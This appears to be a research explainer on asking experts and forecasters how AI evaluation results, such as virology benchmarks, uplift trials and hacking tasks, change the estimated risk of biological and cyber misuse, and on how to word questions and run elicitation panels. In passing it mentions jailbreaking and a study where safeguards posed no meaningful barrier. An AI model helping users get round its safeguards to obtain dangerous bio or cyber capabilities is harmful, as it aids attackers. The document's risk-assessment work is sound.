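# Asking experts and forecasters how AI evaluation results change the risk of misuse

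## What it means to estimate risk given an evaluation result

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Companies and governments evaluate new models partly to find out whether the models could help someone deliberately cause serious harm, such as by starting an epidemic or breaking into a company's network. Such use is called misuse. An evaluation produces a score, but the score alone does not show how probable the harm is. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate this by asking experts in the field and people with a record of accurate forecasting how likely the harm would be if a model reached a stated result.

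The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. When the test appeared in 2025, several publicly available models already outscored most human virologists on it. Suppose a new model matches a team of top virologists. An official deciding whether the company should add safeguards before release needs to know how much this result changes the chance that somebody causes an epidemic in a given year. That chance might rise by a tenth or tenfold, and the test score is compatible with both. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks the same question about a different kind of result: if a study found that an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to synthesise an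 influenza virus, how much more likely would a major epidemic be?

### Tests, trials and panels

The VCT is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring different models, and it measures only the model's own performance. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group an AI model, withhold it from a comparison group, and set both groups the same task. Uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial by the RAND Corporation in which 45 participants drew up plans for a biological attack, some with the internet and a language model and others with the internet only. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher.

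An uplift trial measures something closer to the harm than a benchmark does, but still far from the harm itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters who had looked at one laboratory trial thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. Their risk estimate rose by less than the uplift, which makes sense because someone who can do the laboratory work still has to want an epidemic, obtain materials and avoid arrest.

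Elicitation is a structured way to collect risk estimates from people. Everyone answers the same written question with a probability and follows a set procedure that produces a combined answer. The panels usually include both domain experts, here in virology, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments and may know no biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots) summarises a 2025 study with 46 domain experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. More than three quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute chose its superforecasters based on their results in geopolitical tournaments.

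### The baseline and the conditional estimate

Let H be the harm and E the evaluation result. The baseline estimate, P(H), is the probability a respondent gives to H before she is asked to assume a result. The conditional estimate, P(H|E), is the probability she gives to H assuming E holds.

In an invented example, a respondent thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will cause an epidemic next year that kills 100,000 people. The organisers then tell her to assume that a model has matched a top team of virologists, and she answers 3%. She now expects the epidemic in 30 out of 1,000 possible versions of next year, up from 10. Her estimate has tripled, and the increase of two percentage points adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. An official can compare that figure with the cost of safeguards. In the epidemic study, the median expert's estimate rose in a similar way, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year,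 given a VCT result of this kind.

The comparison is easy to misread because the baseline already allows for the chance that E comes true. Suppose the respondent thought the model had a 20% chance of passing. Her 1% baseline is then a weighted average of 3% if the model passes and 0.5% if it fails, since 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. Her risk estimate after a pass is three times the baseline and six times her estimate after a fail. A respondent who was already certain that the model would pass should not change her estimate when it does. Some studies define the baseline as the risk in the world as respondents expect it to be, including AI, while others define it as the risk from attackers working without AI.

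A conditional estimate should reflect everything the respondent can infer from the evaluation result, not only the harm the model itself would cause. If one model has passed a test, rival models are probably close behind and AI is probably moving faster than she expected, and her estimate should account for both. The official may instead want to know how much risk would be removed by holding back this one model, which P(H|E) will usually overstate.

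### Why anyone has to ask

Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past claims, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes that an AI model helped cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe data on realised harm from AI as scarce across the board, though they add that for biological weapons the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because twenty years would pass without an attack 82% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and 36% of the time if it were 5%. The attack-free years also mostly came before capable AI, so they bear on the baseline much more than on the conditional estimate.

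Better tests would help, but no test covers the last stages of an attack. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the trials that existed at the end of 2024 and concluded that the models of that time posed no immediate risk. Newer models have made that conclusion out of date, but the paper's account of the stages of a biological attack has held up better. Access to information is typically an early stage, and an attacker still needs specialised skills and equipment, and must then produce and release the agent. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information with these later stages.

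AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, instead of estimating risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues object that these thresholds measure the source of a risk but leave out who the attackers are, what they want and how the harm would happen. Setting a threshold also requires some view of the probabilities, written down or not, because someone has to decide that one level of ability is dangerous and the level below it is not.

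### From reactors and senators to AI tests

Expert elicitation is older than the problem of estimating AI risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for its own work.

A survey by Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was closer in subject but much rougher in execution. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questionnaires to 132 experts on security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. Among other things, he asked for the probability of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities. The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were far higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, and the ten-year answers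 ranged from 0 to 100%. Lugar didn't ask respondents to assume anything before estimating the probability of an attack, so their answers were only baseline estimates.

Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, told readers that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Few of them took the hint. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, traced 119 documents that cite the survey and found that 105 of them used it uncritically. Of the 94 that quoted its figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. The most alarming figure in the survey, a combined risk of attack with some weapon of mass destruction "as high as 50%" within five years, came with no working, and Booker and colleagues could find no combination of the averages or medians that produced it. (Compounding the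 four medians as if the risks were independent gives 48%, which is close, but Lugar had warned that this calculation was invalid.)

None of the attacks that Lugar asked about had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, and they judge the experts to have been poor predictors. That seems fair only for the experts who gave high estimates. Three full five-year periods had passed. If the median estimate of 10% was right for each period, the chance of seeing no biological attack in all three was 73%, so the absence of attacks is little evidence against that estimate. If an estimate of 55% was right, the chance was 9%. The record can barely distinguish 10% from 1%.

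The first attempts to tie estimates to AI test results were made in 2024, on a small scale. Phuong and colleagues had forecasters predict what language models would be able to do and how this would affect society, but measured the effect by whether AI would appear among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological threats, and acknowledged that it was difficult to turn the results into a calibrated risk threshold. A pilot on cyberattacks by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, and Righetti's work on lone attackers followed in 2025.

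### Three ways to put the question

Those three projects asked for different things. In the epidemic study, respondents read a description of a test result and estimated the final risk, which was the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The official can use that number directly, but it doesn't show how the respondent reasoned from the test result to the epidemic.

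Righetti asked about the components of the risk separately, using a model with six quantities: how many people of a given kind there are, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would still stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. An AI result changes only some of these, and the model combines all six into a yearly risk. Two people who disagree about the total can then find out whether they disagree about laboratory skill or about how many people want to start an epidemic. The estimate covers only attacks by one person or a very small group, so it leaves out state programmes and larger organisations.

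Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five hacking tasks from a benchmark, from easiest to hardest. For each task, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. They ranked the tasks by first solve time, the time the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. A line through the answers gives an estimate for any model whose limit lies in that range, so researchers don't have to reconvene the experts for every new model. But the line covers only one step of the attack, and the chance of the whole attack succeeding, or the damage it would do, needs further estimates.

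### The case against numbers

Many specialists think that probabilities should not be used to analyze terrorism, or at least not in the form that engineers use. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticize a standard formula, in which risk is the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times the damage. An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the defender's published analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The ranking is then wrong because it was published, since the attacks it places highest have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, the ranking makes itself correct,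 and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn things the defender does not know. In an example from Brown and Cox, experts correctly estimate that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, so the defender expects B and, on their advice, guards only against it. But the attacker can investigate B first, and 40% of the time he finds that it would fail and switches to A. Allowing for this, guarding only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000.

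The problem with rankings applies only partly to AI evaluations. An official deciding on safeguards for a model is not choosing which port to defend, and an estimate of the final risk is supposed to cover whatever attackers end up choosing. The point about information applies more strongly, because attackers can use a capable model to investigate their options. A respondent who assumes that the model only gives the same attackers better help with the same plans will miss part of its effect.

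Other critics have objected more to how risk estimates are made than to the idea of making them. The National Research Council, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes in the US government's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, and probability models far more detailed than the data could support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted 2006 testimony by the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, who warned that focusing on technology alone leads people to speculate about nightmare scenarios and neglect what actual adversaries intend and can do. An AI benchmark measures only the technology, which is a reason to ask about attackers as well, as Righetti does.

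Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the official will decide either way, and that an unstated judgment is harder to check than a stated one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues compare a forecast that damage will rise "significantly", which hardly any outcome could refute, with a forecast that it will rise tenfold, which a reviewer can check against the next year's losses. Righetti makes a similar case for stating disagreements openly. Experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models, and once the inputs are written down, a reader can at least look for the one they disagree on.

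This answer is more convincing for cyberattacks than for epidemics. Cyberattacks are frequent, so a badly wrong forecast of losses should become apparent within a few years. For epidemics, the chance of ten years without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without an epidemic would be only weak evidence about which estimate is right. For harms that rare, checking an estimate mostly means checking the reasons behind it. The practices that Righetti draws from the terrorism literature suit such cases: keeping the model simple enough for an outsider to follow, explaining how each estimate was reached, including a representative range of experts, and revising when new evidence arrives.

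## Writing the question: the evaluation result and the harm

A reader can check a respondent's reasons only if she knows how the respondent understood the question, and experts sometimes interpret the same wording differently. Only seven experts completed the 2025 cyberattack pilot, and Murray, Papadatos and colleagues then had to discard responses from two experts who had misread what they were asked. A conditional question can have problems in either the evaluation result that respondents assume or the harm whose probability they estimate.

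### Which result to assume

A benchmark score is the easiest result to ask about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues prefer benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model, and a given score means the same thing from year to year. They regard uplift trials and red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour) as more comprehensive, but those results apply to one model and soon go out of date. However, a benchmark tests the model alone on a tidy problem that somebody else has chosen. It leaves out the inexperienced user, the laboratory and the police, all of which can affect whether an attempt at misuse succeeds.

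Organisers can make a score easier for most people to picture by comparing it with human experts' performance instead of giving a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked about a model that matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. But the test is the same, so the comparison doesn't link the result any more closely to an epidemic. It also makes respondents more likely to assume that the model can do everything else a virologist can.

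A controlled trial of novices is closer to the harm, because it measures how much of the model's ability people can put to use. That can be much less than the model can do alone. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found that the best model working alone often beat non-experts who were using models. But a trial also removes obstacles that an attacker would face. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey was about a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave novices all the laboratory materials.

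In a planning trial, such as RAND's (2024), experts score attack plans. The plans can cover some steps that the laboratory trial leaves out, such as procurement, secrecy and release, but nobody has to carry out the plans, and the result is the experts' opinion. In one of Righetti's conditions, science graduates with an AI model spend two weeks on a plan, and judges appointed by the US national security community give it an average of 7 out of 9. How alarming that score is depends on the judges. In another of his conditions, judges estimate whether a proposed virus would spread, so respondents must assume a result that is itself a forecast.

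The laboratory trial tests whether people can do the bench work, and the planning exercise tests nearly everything else. Righetti's main scenario therefore assumes a positive result in both. This leaves respondents less to guess, but the scenario is less likely to occur than either result alone.

### The details respondents fill in for themselves

The organisers of the cyberattack pilot told experts to assume that "this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". To base an estimate on this, the experts wanted to know what level of defence to assume, how good the average gang is at using language models, and how long the gang has. It was also unclear whether the model could solve the task consistently or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues noticed that experts were answering with slightly different assumptions.

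The individual answers show how much such readings can differ. For the easiest task, six of the seven panellists first gave estimates between 25% and 35%, where 25% was the chance of success without any model. The seventh gave 75%, then dropped to 30% after the discussion. Another panellist gave 45% for a task that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, but 40% for one that had taken 123 minutes, because she thought the longer task was more tedious than difficult. The two discussion groups also pictured different attackers. One pictured gangs with little technical skill, whom a capable model would help a great deal, while the other stressed how few people know how to use a model well.

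Whether a model can solve a task depends partly on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, so one expert could truthfully say that it can solve the task and another that it can't. In their later work, Murray, Barrett and colleagues specified that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks too, and mostly fails at harder ones. This removes the ambiguity but may be stricter than an attacker needs. An attacker searching for a flaw in a program can try a hundred times and keep the one success, though an attacker whose failed attempt alerts the victim needs the model to be right the first time.

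The pilot's organisers dealt with access to the model by telling the experts to assume that the attacker could use all its abilities, whether by getting round the safeguards or by obtaining the model's weights, the files needed to run it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for nine kinds of cyberattack. This simplifies the expert's job, but someone must then adjust the forecast for the chance that the attacker gets access. If an attacker succeeds 25% of the time without the model and 50% with it, and has a 40% chance of getting access, the forecast should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%.

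If a question leaves out safeguards, respondents can reasonably make very different assumptions about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median risk of 1.25% a year when experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% when they also assumed measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. The question should also describe how well the safeguards work, not just state that they are "on". In the Scale AI study, nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

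Righetti's laboratory condition is a good model for specifying the remaining details. He describes a randomised trial in the first quarter of 2026 with 100 science graduates. One group has the best models of that date, in versions that don't refuse risky requests, and the other has the internet and AI no better than that of 2023. Everyone gets three months, $100,000 and a financial incentive to succeed. He also tells respondents to assume that the study is high quality and that another group replicates it. Without this instruction, a respondent who distrusts single studies would discount the result, and her answer would reflect her view of the researchers as well as her view of the risk.

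Even Righetti words the increase inconsistently once. His introduction refers to AI enabling "10% more" graduates to make the virus, but his formal condition specifies 10 percentage points more. He estimates that about 1% of science graduates could already make it, so an increase of 10 percentage points would raise the share to about 11%, while a 10% increase would raise it only to about 1.1%.

AI respondents make the same kind of mistake with quantities. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes an experiment that used panels of language models in place of human experts. The background sheet listed a payment rate of 30% and an amount paid of $550,000. The $550,000 applied only to cases where a payment was made, so the average over all cases was $165,000. The estimates were off until the researchers stated which quantity they wanted.

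When a condition is this precise, real results rarely match it. Active Site's trial had 153 novices, lasted eight weeks and tested three core tasks, so readers can't look up its result directly in Righetti's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking respondents to imagine a repeat of Active Site's trial, with the same design, tasks and sample size but newer models, and varying only the result. Because the trial had already taken place, one sentence was enough to specify dozens of details, and anyone who repeats the trial can compare the outcome with the conditions in the survey.

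### News or intervention

A respondent who understands every detail of a condition can still interpret it in two ways. She can treat the result as news about the world and update her view of AI progress in general, or she can treat it as an intervention that gives one model one ability and leaves everything else as she expected. If H is the harm and E is the evaluation result, statisticians write the first reading as P(H|E) and the second as P(H|do(E)).

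In an invented example, a respondent thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is advancing fast and a 75% chance that it is advancing slowly. A new model would pass a virology test with 90% probability if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. She puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at the following levels:

| | Model lacks the ability | Model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.2% | 0.4% |
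| Fast progress | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The ability itself adds 0.2 percentage points in either case. Her baseline, averaged over all four cases, is 0.46%.

Now she learns that the model has passed. The model passes in 300 of 1,000 possible cases. Progress is fast in 225 of those 300 and slow in the other 75, so she should now think fast progress is 75% likely. Her estimate becomes 0.75 × 1.2% + 0.25 × 0.4% = 1.0%. Under the intervention reading, she learns nothing about progress, so fast progress stays at 25% and her estimate is 0.25 × 1.2% + 0.75 × 0.4% = 0.6%. Both estimates are correct answers to the same sentence, but the first is about two-thirds higher than the second.

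An official who has seen the model pass and is considering withholding it also needs to know how much that would lower the risk. Fast progress is 75% likely whatever she does, so the risk without this model would be 0.75 × 1.0% + 0.25 × 0.2% = 0.8%. Withholding it would therefore lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, from 1.0% to 0.8%. If she had taken the rise from 0.46% to 1.0% as the effect of the model, she would have expected a reduction of 0.54 points, nearly three times as large.

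In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, respondents are likely to treat the evaluation result as news about how fast AI is advancing. Most did not expect a model to match the top virology team until after 2030, so assuming this result in early 2026 meant assuming that AI was years ahead of their expectations. They were also estimating the risk in 2028, when other models would probably have replaced the tested one, so they had to guess how good those models would be. The date of the result is also ambiguous. The main chart's caption in the institute's memo refers to results "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, while the institute's post refers to an evaluation "performed" then. A result first achieved in 2026 means a new ability, but an evaluation performed in 2026 could confirm an ability that attackers had been using for a year. The difference matters because OpenAI's o3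 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

Other studies limit how much respondents may infer. Righetti tells them to assume that the model can't replace a top machine-learning engineer. This rules out runaway progress, but respondents can still conclude that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Murray, Barrett and colleagues encourage experts to infer what broader skills a model would have if it could solve the stated task, but they ask only about attackers who use that model, so the answers should not reflect progress in rival models.

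Organisers who want the intervention reading should explain why only one ability has changed. For example, they could say that the developer trained the model on virology data its competitors lack. Without an explanation, respondents would reasonably infer that other abilities have changed too, and some will assume this even if asked not to.

### What counts as the harm

The main studies define the harm differently, even when they appear to be estimating the same thing.

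| Study | Harm | Period | Causes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, first survey | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Any human cause |
| Forecasting Research Institute, second survey | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages | 2028 | Attacks and accidents |
| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths within three years | Yearly risk | Attacks by up to five people acting alone |
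| Murray, Quarks and colleagues | Economic damage in dollars | Yearly average | Nine kinds of cyberattack |

Every epidemic that meets the definition in the institute's first survey also meets the broader definition in its second, so a consistent person asked both questions at the same time should never give the second a lower probability. The median baseline was 0.3% in both surveys, but the panels were different, so the match doesn't establish that they agreed. A more worried panel using the narrower definition could give the same median as a less worried panel using the broader one.

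How much the money clause adds depends on what "damages" means. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate 100,000 deaths come to about $830 billion, so if damages include the value of lives lost, the two thresholds are close together and the clause adds little. If damages mean only lost output, the clause adds outbreaks that governments stop early at great expense. Read literally, it would even cover a livestock disease. The clause could also change how much a capable model seems to raise the risk. If AI mainly helps clumsy attackers, who cause panic and shutdowns but few deaths, a definition with the clause would capture much of the increase that a definition based only on deaths would miss.

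Counting accidents has a more predictable effect, because it dilutes any increase in the risk of attack. Suppose the baseline of 0.3% is half accidents and half attacks, and a new model triples the risk of attack without affecting accidents. The total only doubles, to 0.6%. Righetti leaves accidents out, and he suspects this helps to explain why his baseline of 0.15% is lower than the first survey's 0.3%. He also leaves out states and larger groups, which lowers his figure further. His lower threshold for deaths should raise it, but probably not by much, because he thinks 95% of the epidemics lone attackers might start would kill at least 100,000 people.

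The time limit needs the same care. If somebody releases a virus in November 2028, most of the deaths will come in 2029, so a question about an epidemic causing 100,000 deaths "in 2028" leaves it unclear whether that epidemic counts. Righetti's three-year window for deaths solves this. Proving that humans caused an epidemic can take much longer, as the continuing dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows. Organisers who hope to score the forecasts later therefore have to name someone whose verdict they will accept.

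A threshold also doesn't distinguish between harms of different sizes above it. In an illustration that Righetti gave his reviewers, an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is a little over a million, and the worst case accounts for about 96% of it. A question only about epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths treats the last two cases as equal. Asking for expected damage avoids this and is the better choice for frequent harms such as cyberattacks. But Murray, Quarks and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, while acknowledging that an attack on critical infrastructure may kill people. For epidemics, a practical compromise is to ask for the probability of passing two or three thresholds.

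### One question, rewritten

Many people would find this question natural: "If AI becomes as good as a virologist, how likely is a bioterrorist attack?" The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is a version that a panel could answer.

| Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "If AI..." | Suppose that in the first half of 2027 an independent laboratory repeats Active Site's trial with the best models then on sale, and a second laboratory confirms the result. |
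| "...becomes as good as a virologist..." | In both trials, 25% of novices with a model complete all three core tasks, compared with 5% of novices with only the internet. |
| (Nothing about safeguards) | The models in the trials answer every request. The public versions refuse dangerous ones, but a determined user can get round this within a day. |
| (Nothing about other AI) | Draw whatever conclusions you think right about other models and the pace of AI progress. |
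| "...how likely is..." | What is the probability, as a percentage, that between 1 January and 31 December 2028 |
| "...a bioterrorist attack?" | somebody will deliberately release a disease agent that kills more than 100,000 people within three years of its release? |

The question no longer uses the comparison with virologists, because models have matched a top team on the VCT since 2025 and assuming that result would tell respondents nothing new. It instead uses a novice result that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its own panel, so the new answers can be compared with that panel's, although that panel was also counting accidents and financial damage. The fourth line specifies the news reading so that respondents don't each choose their own.

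The organisers should first ask the last two lines on their own, to get a baseline for the same harm. They should then ask the full question, and ask it again with the added condition that the developers withdraw the tested models on the day the second laboratory reports, while their competitors carry on as before. The difference between the last two answers is the panel's estimate of how much risk the withdrawal would remove.

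## Choosing the panel, running the rounds and combining the answers

Few people can answer these questions, because they require knowledge of both AI and the field where someone might misuse it. For the cyberattack pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend and two left halfway through the workshop, so seven finished. After the two misreadings, five people's answers were left to analyse. For a longer study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

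*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both AI and the relevant field, and that such people are even scarcer than domain experts in general. They considered superforecasters a partial substitute, but left open whether a generalist could judge, for example, how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

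### Who agrees to take part

When most people decline, the panel may not resemble the field. Suppose half of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited were worried about AI-assisted attacks, and 30% of them accepted, while only 12% of the others did. Nine people would take part, and six or seven of them would be worried. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, because the people who declined gave no estimates.

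Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting people who disagree. Righetti's six experts were a convenience sample (people he could easily reach), but he deliberately picked some whose published views differed. His five superforecasters were recommended by the Forecasting Research Institute, which had seen their work in its own epidemic study, and he didn't know their opinions beforehand. For that study, the institute recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Mixing sources helps because people who go to such workshops have presumably already decided that the risk deserves their time, while a professor who runs a virus laboratory may not have thought about it at all.

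A panel also contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. Experts in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, an average of n answers is only as precise as an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, five respondents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Once a panel has a handful of people from the same circle, adding one person with a different background improves the average more than adding ten more from that circle.

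The pay is modest for senior people. The cyberattack pilot offered $200 for a two-hour workshop to those who could accept payment. Righetti paid experts $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work, or about $200 and $80 an hour.

Time is the bigger obstacle. In the longer cyberattack study, experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability for one attack scenario. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of four numbers and a written reason, and the experts made each estimate twice, so a complete set of answers came to 400 numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues reduced the work by skipping steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since AI could hardly improve on that. Even so, Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimated that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. At $200 an hour, nine experts working 40 hours each would cost $72,000.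 The study had nine scenarios, and the researchers used language models instead of experts for the other eight.

### The IDEA protocol

Both cyberattack studies followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. It has four steps:

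1. Each respondent reads the background material and answers alone, giving reasons.
2. The respondents look at each other's answers and reasons, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the points where they differ.
3. Each respondent answers again, alone.
4. The organisers combine the second set of answers with a formula.

The group discusses the question to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Members don't have to agree, because the formula combines any answers that still differ. Some organisers also hide who gave which answer, so that nobody defers to a well-known expert. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds.

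In the pilot, the experts had seven and a half minutes per hacking task to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise. The organisers list the short deliberation as a limitation. In the longer study, the experts did both rounds of estimates in their own time and met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also recommend some training beforehand, including advice on good forecasting practice and simple exercises that show people how overconfident they are.

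IDEA also has its own way of asking for a number. Instead of one figure, the respondent gives four:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- her best guess
- her confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Asking an expert for her lowest and highest plausible values first makes her think of reasons for a low answer and a high one before she gives her best estimate. Letting her choose the confidence level for that range helps because people who have to give a 90% range usually make it too narrow.

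The organisers then have to convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. A common method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. Suppose a respondent's best guess for an attacker's chance of success is 4%, her range is 2% to 8%, and she is 60% confident in it. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 1% to 10%. For very rare events, this method can produce negative probabilities. A best guess of 0.3% with a lowest value of 0.05% and 50% confidence would give a new lowest value of -0.15%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues avoid this by fitting each answer to a curve that cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

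Ranges are also harder to interpret when the question is about the probability of a single event. The number of ransomware gangs has a true value, but nobody could observe a true probability of an epidemic in 2028, because the epidemic will either happen or not. The most useful way to read such a range is as how far the respondent thinks her estimate might move if she knew much more. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a simpler version of IDEA that asks only for the two bounds and a best estimate.

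Murray, Quarks and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts evidently adjusted their ranges, while others gave ranges that were almost unrelated to how unusual their answers were.

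### What discussion does to the answers

Discussion works well at removing mistakes. On the pilot's easiest task, one panellist's answer of 75% raised the average of the seven answers from 28% to 35%. After discussion, the panellist lowered it to 30%.

But discussion can make people agree with whoever is in the room. The pilot's organisers used two discussion groups because they understood that people tend not to be fully heard in groups of more than five. On the fourth task, three experts in one group started at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. Two experts in the other group started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. The experts within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Anyone who saw only one group would have thought the experts were close to a consensus.

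This also makes the final answers less independent than the first ones. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the usual formulas for combining answers assume independent judgements. Organisers should therefore publish both rounds, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did, and run at least two groups if they have enough people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, in which superforecasters and domain experts first answered alone, then discussed the questions with others from their own group, and finally met in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts after each stage, so the organisers could tell what each kind of discussion had changed.

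### Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke

IDEA borrows from three older methods. In a classical Delphi study, respondents never meet. They answer, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Nobody can dominate, but a respondent who misunderstands the question may continue to do so, because they have no conversation in which someone would notice.

The Sheffield method relies much more heavily on conversation. A facilitator teaches the experts some probability and then helps them express what they believe. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes one technique in which each expert distributes chips among bins that represent ranges of values, putting more chips in the ranges she thinks are more likely. The group then works towards a single distribution that everyone can accept. This suits a decision-maker who wants one answer with an agreed explanation,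 but it works less well for AI risk because experts' estimates can differ a hundredfold, and an agreed distribution may hide that disagreement.

Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, gives more weight to people who have shown that they estimate well. Respondents first answer calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know. In a simplified version, a respondent gives a range for each question that she is 90% sure contains the truth. About one answer in ten should fall outside her ranges. If five out of ten do, she is badly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would miss five or more only 0.16% of the time, and her forecasts get almost no weight. Among respondents who do well on this test, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

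Narrow ranges alone are a poor reason to trust an expert. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. Cooke's test deals with this, but according to *Reconciliation of expert priors*, methods that weight experts by performance often leave only a very small minority with any influence, and in many cases only one. An organiser who has worked hard to recruit a panel may be unwilling to discard most of its answers.

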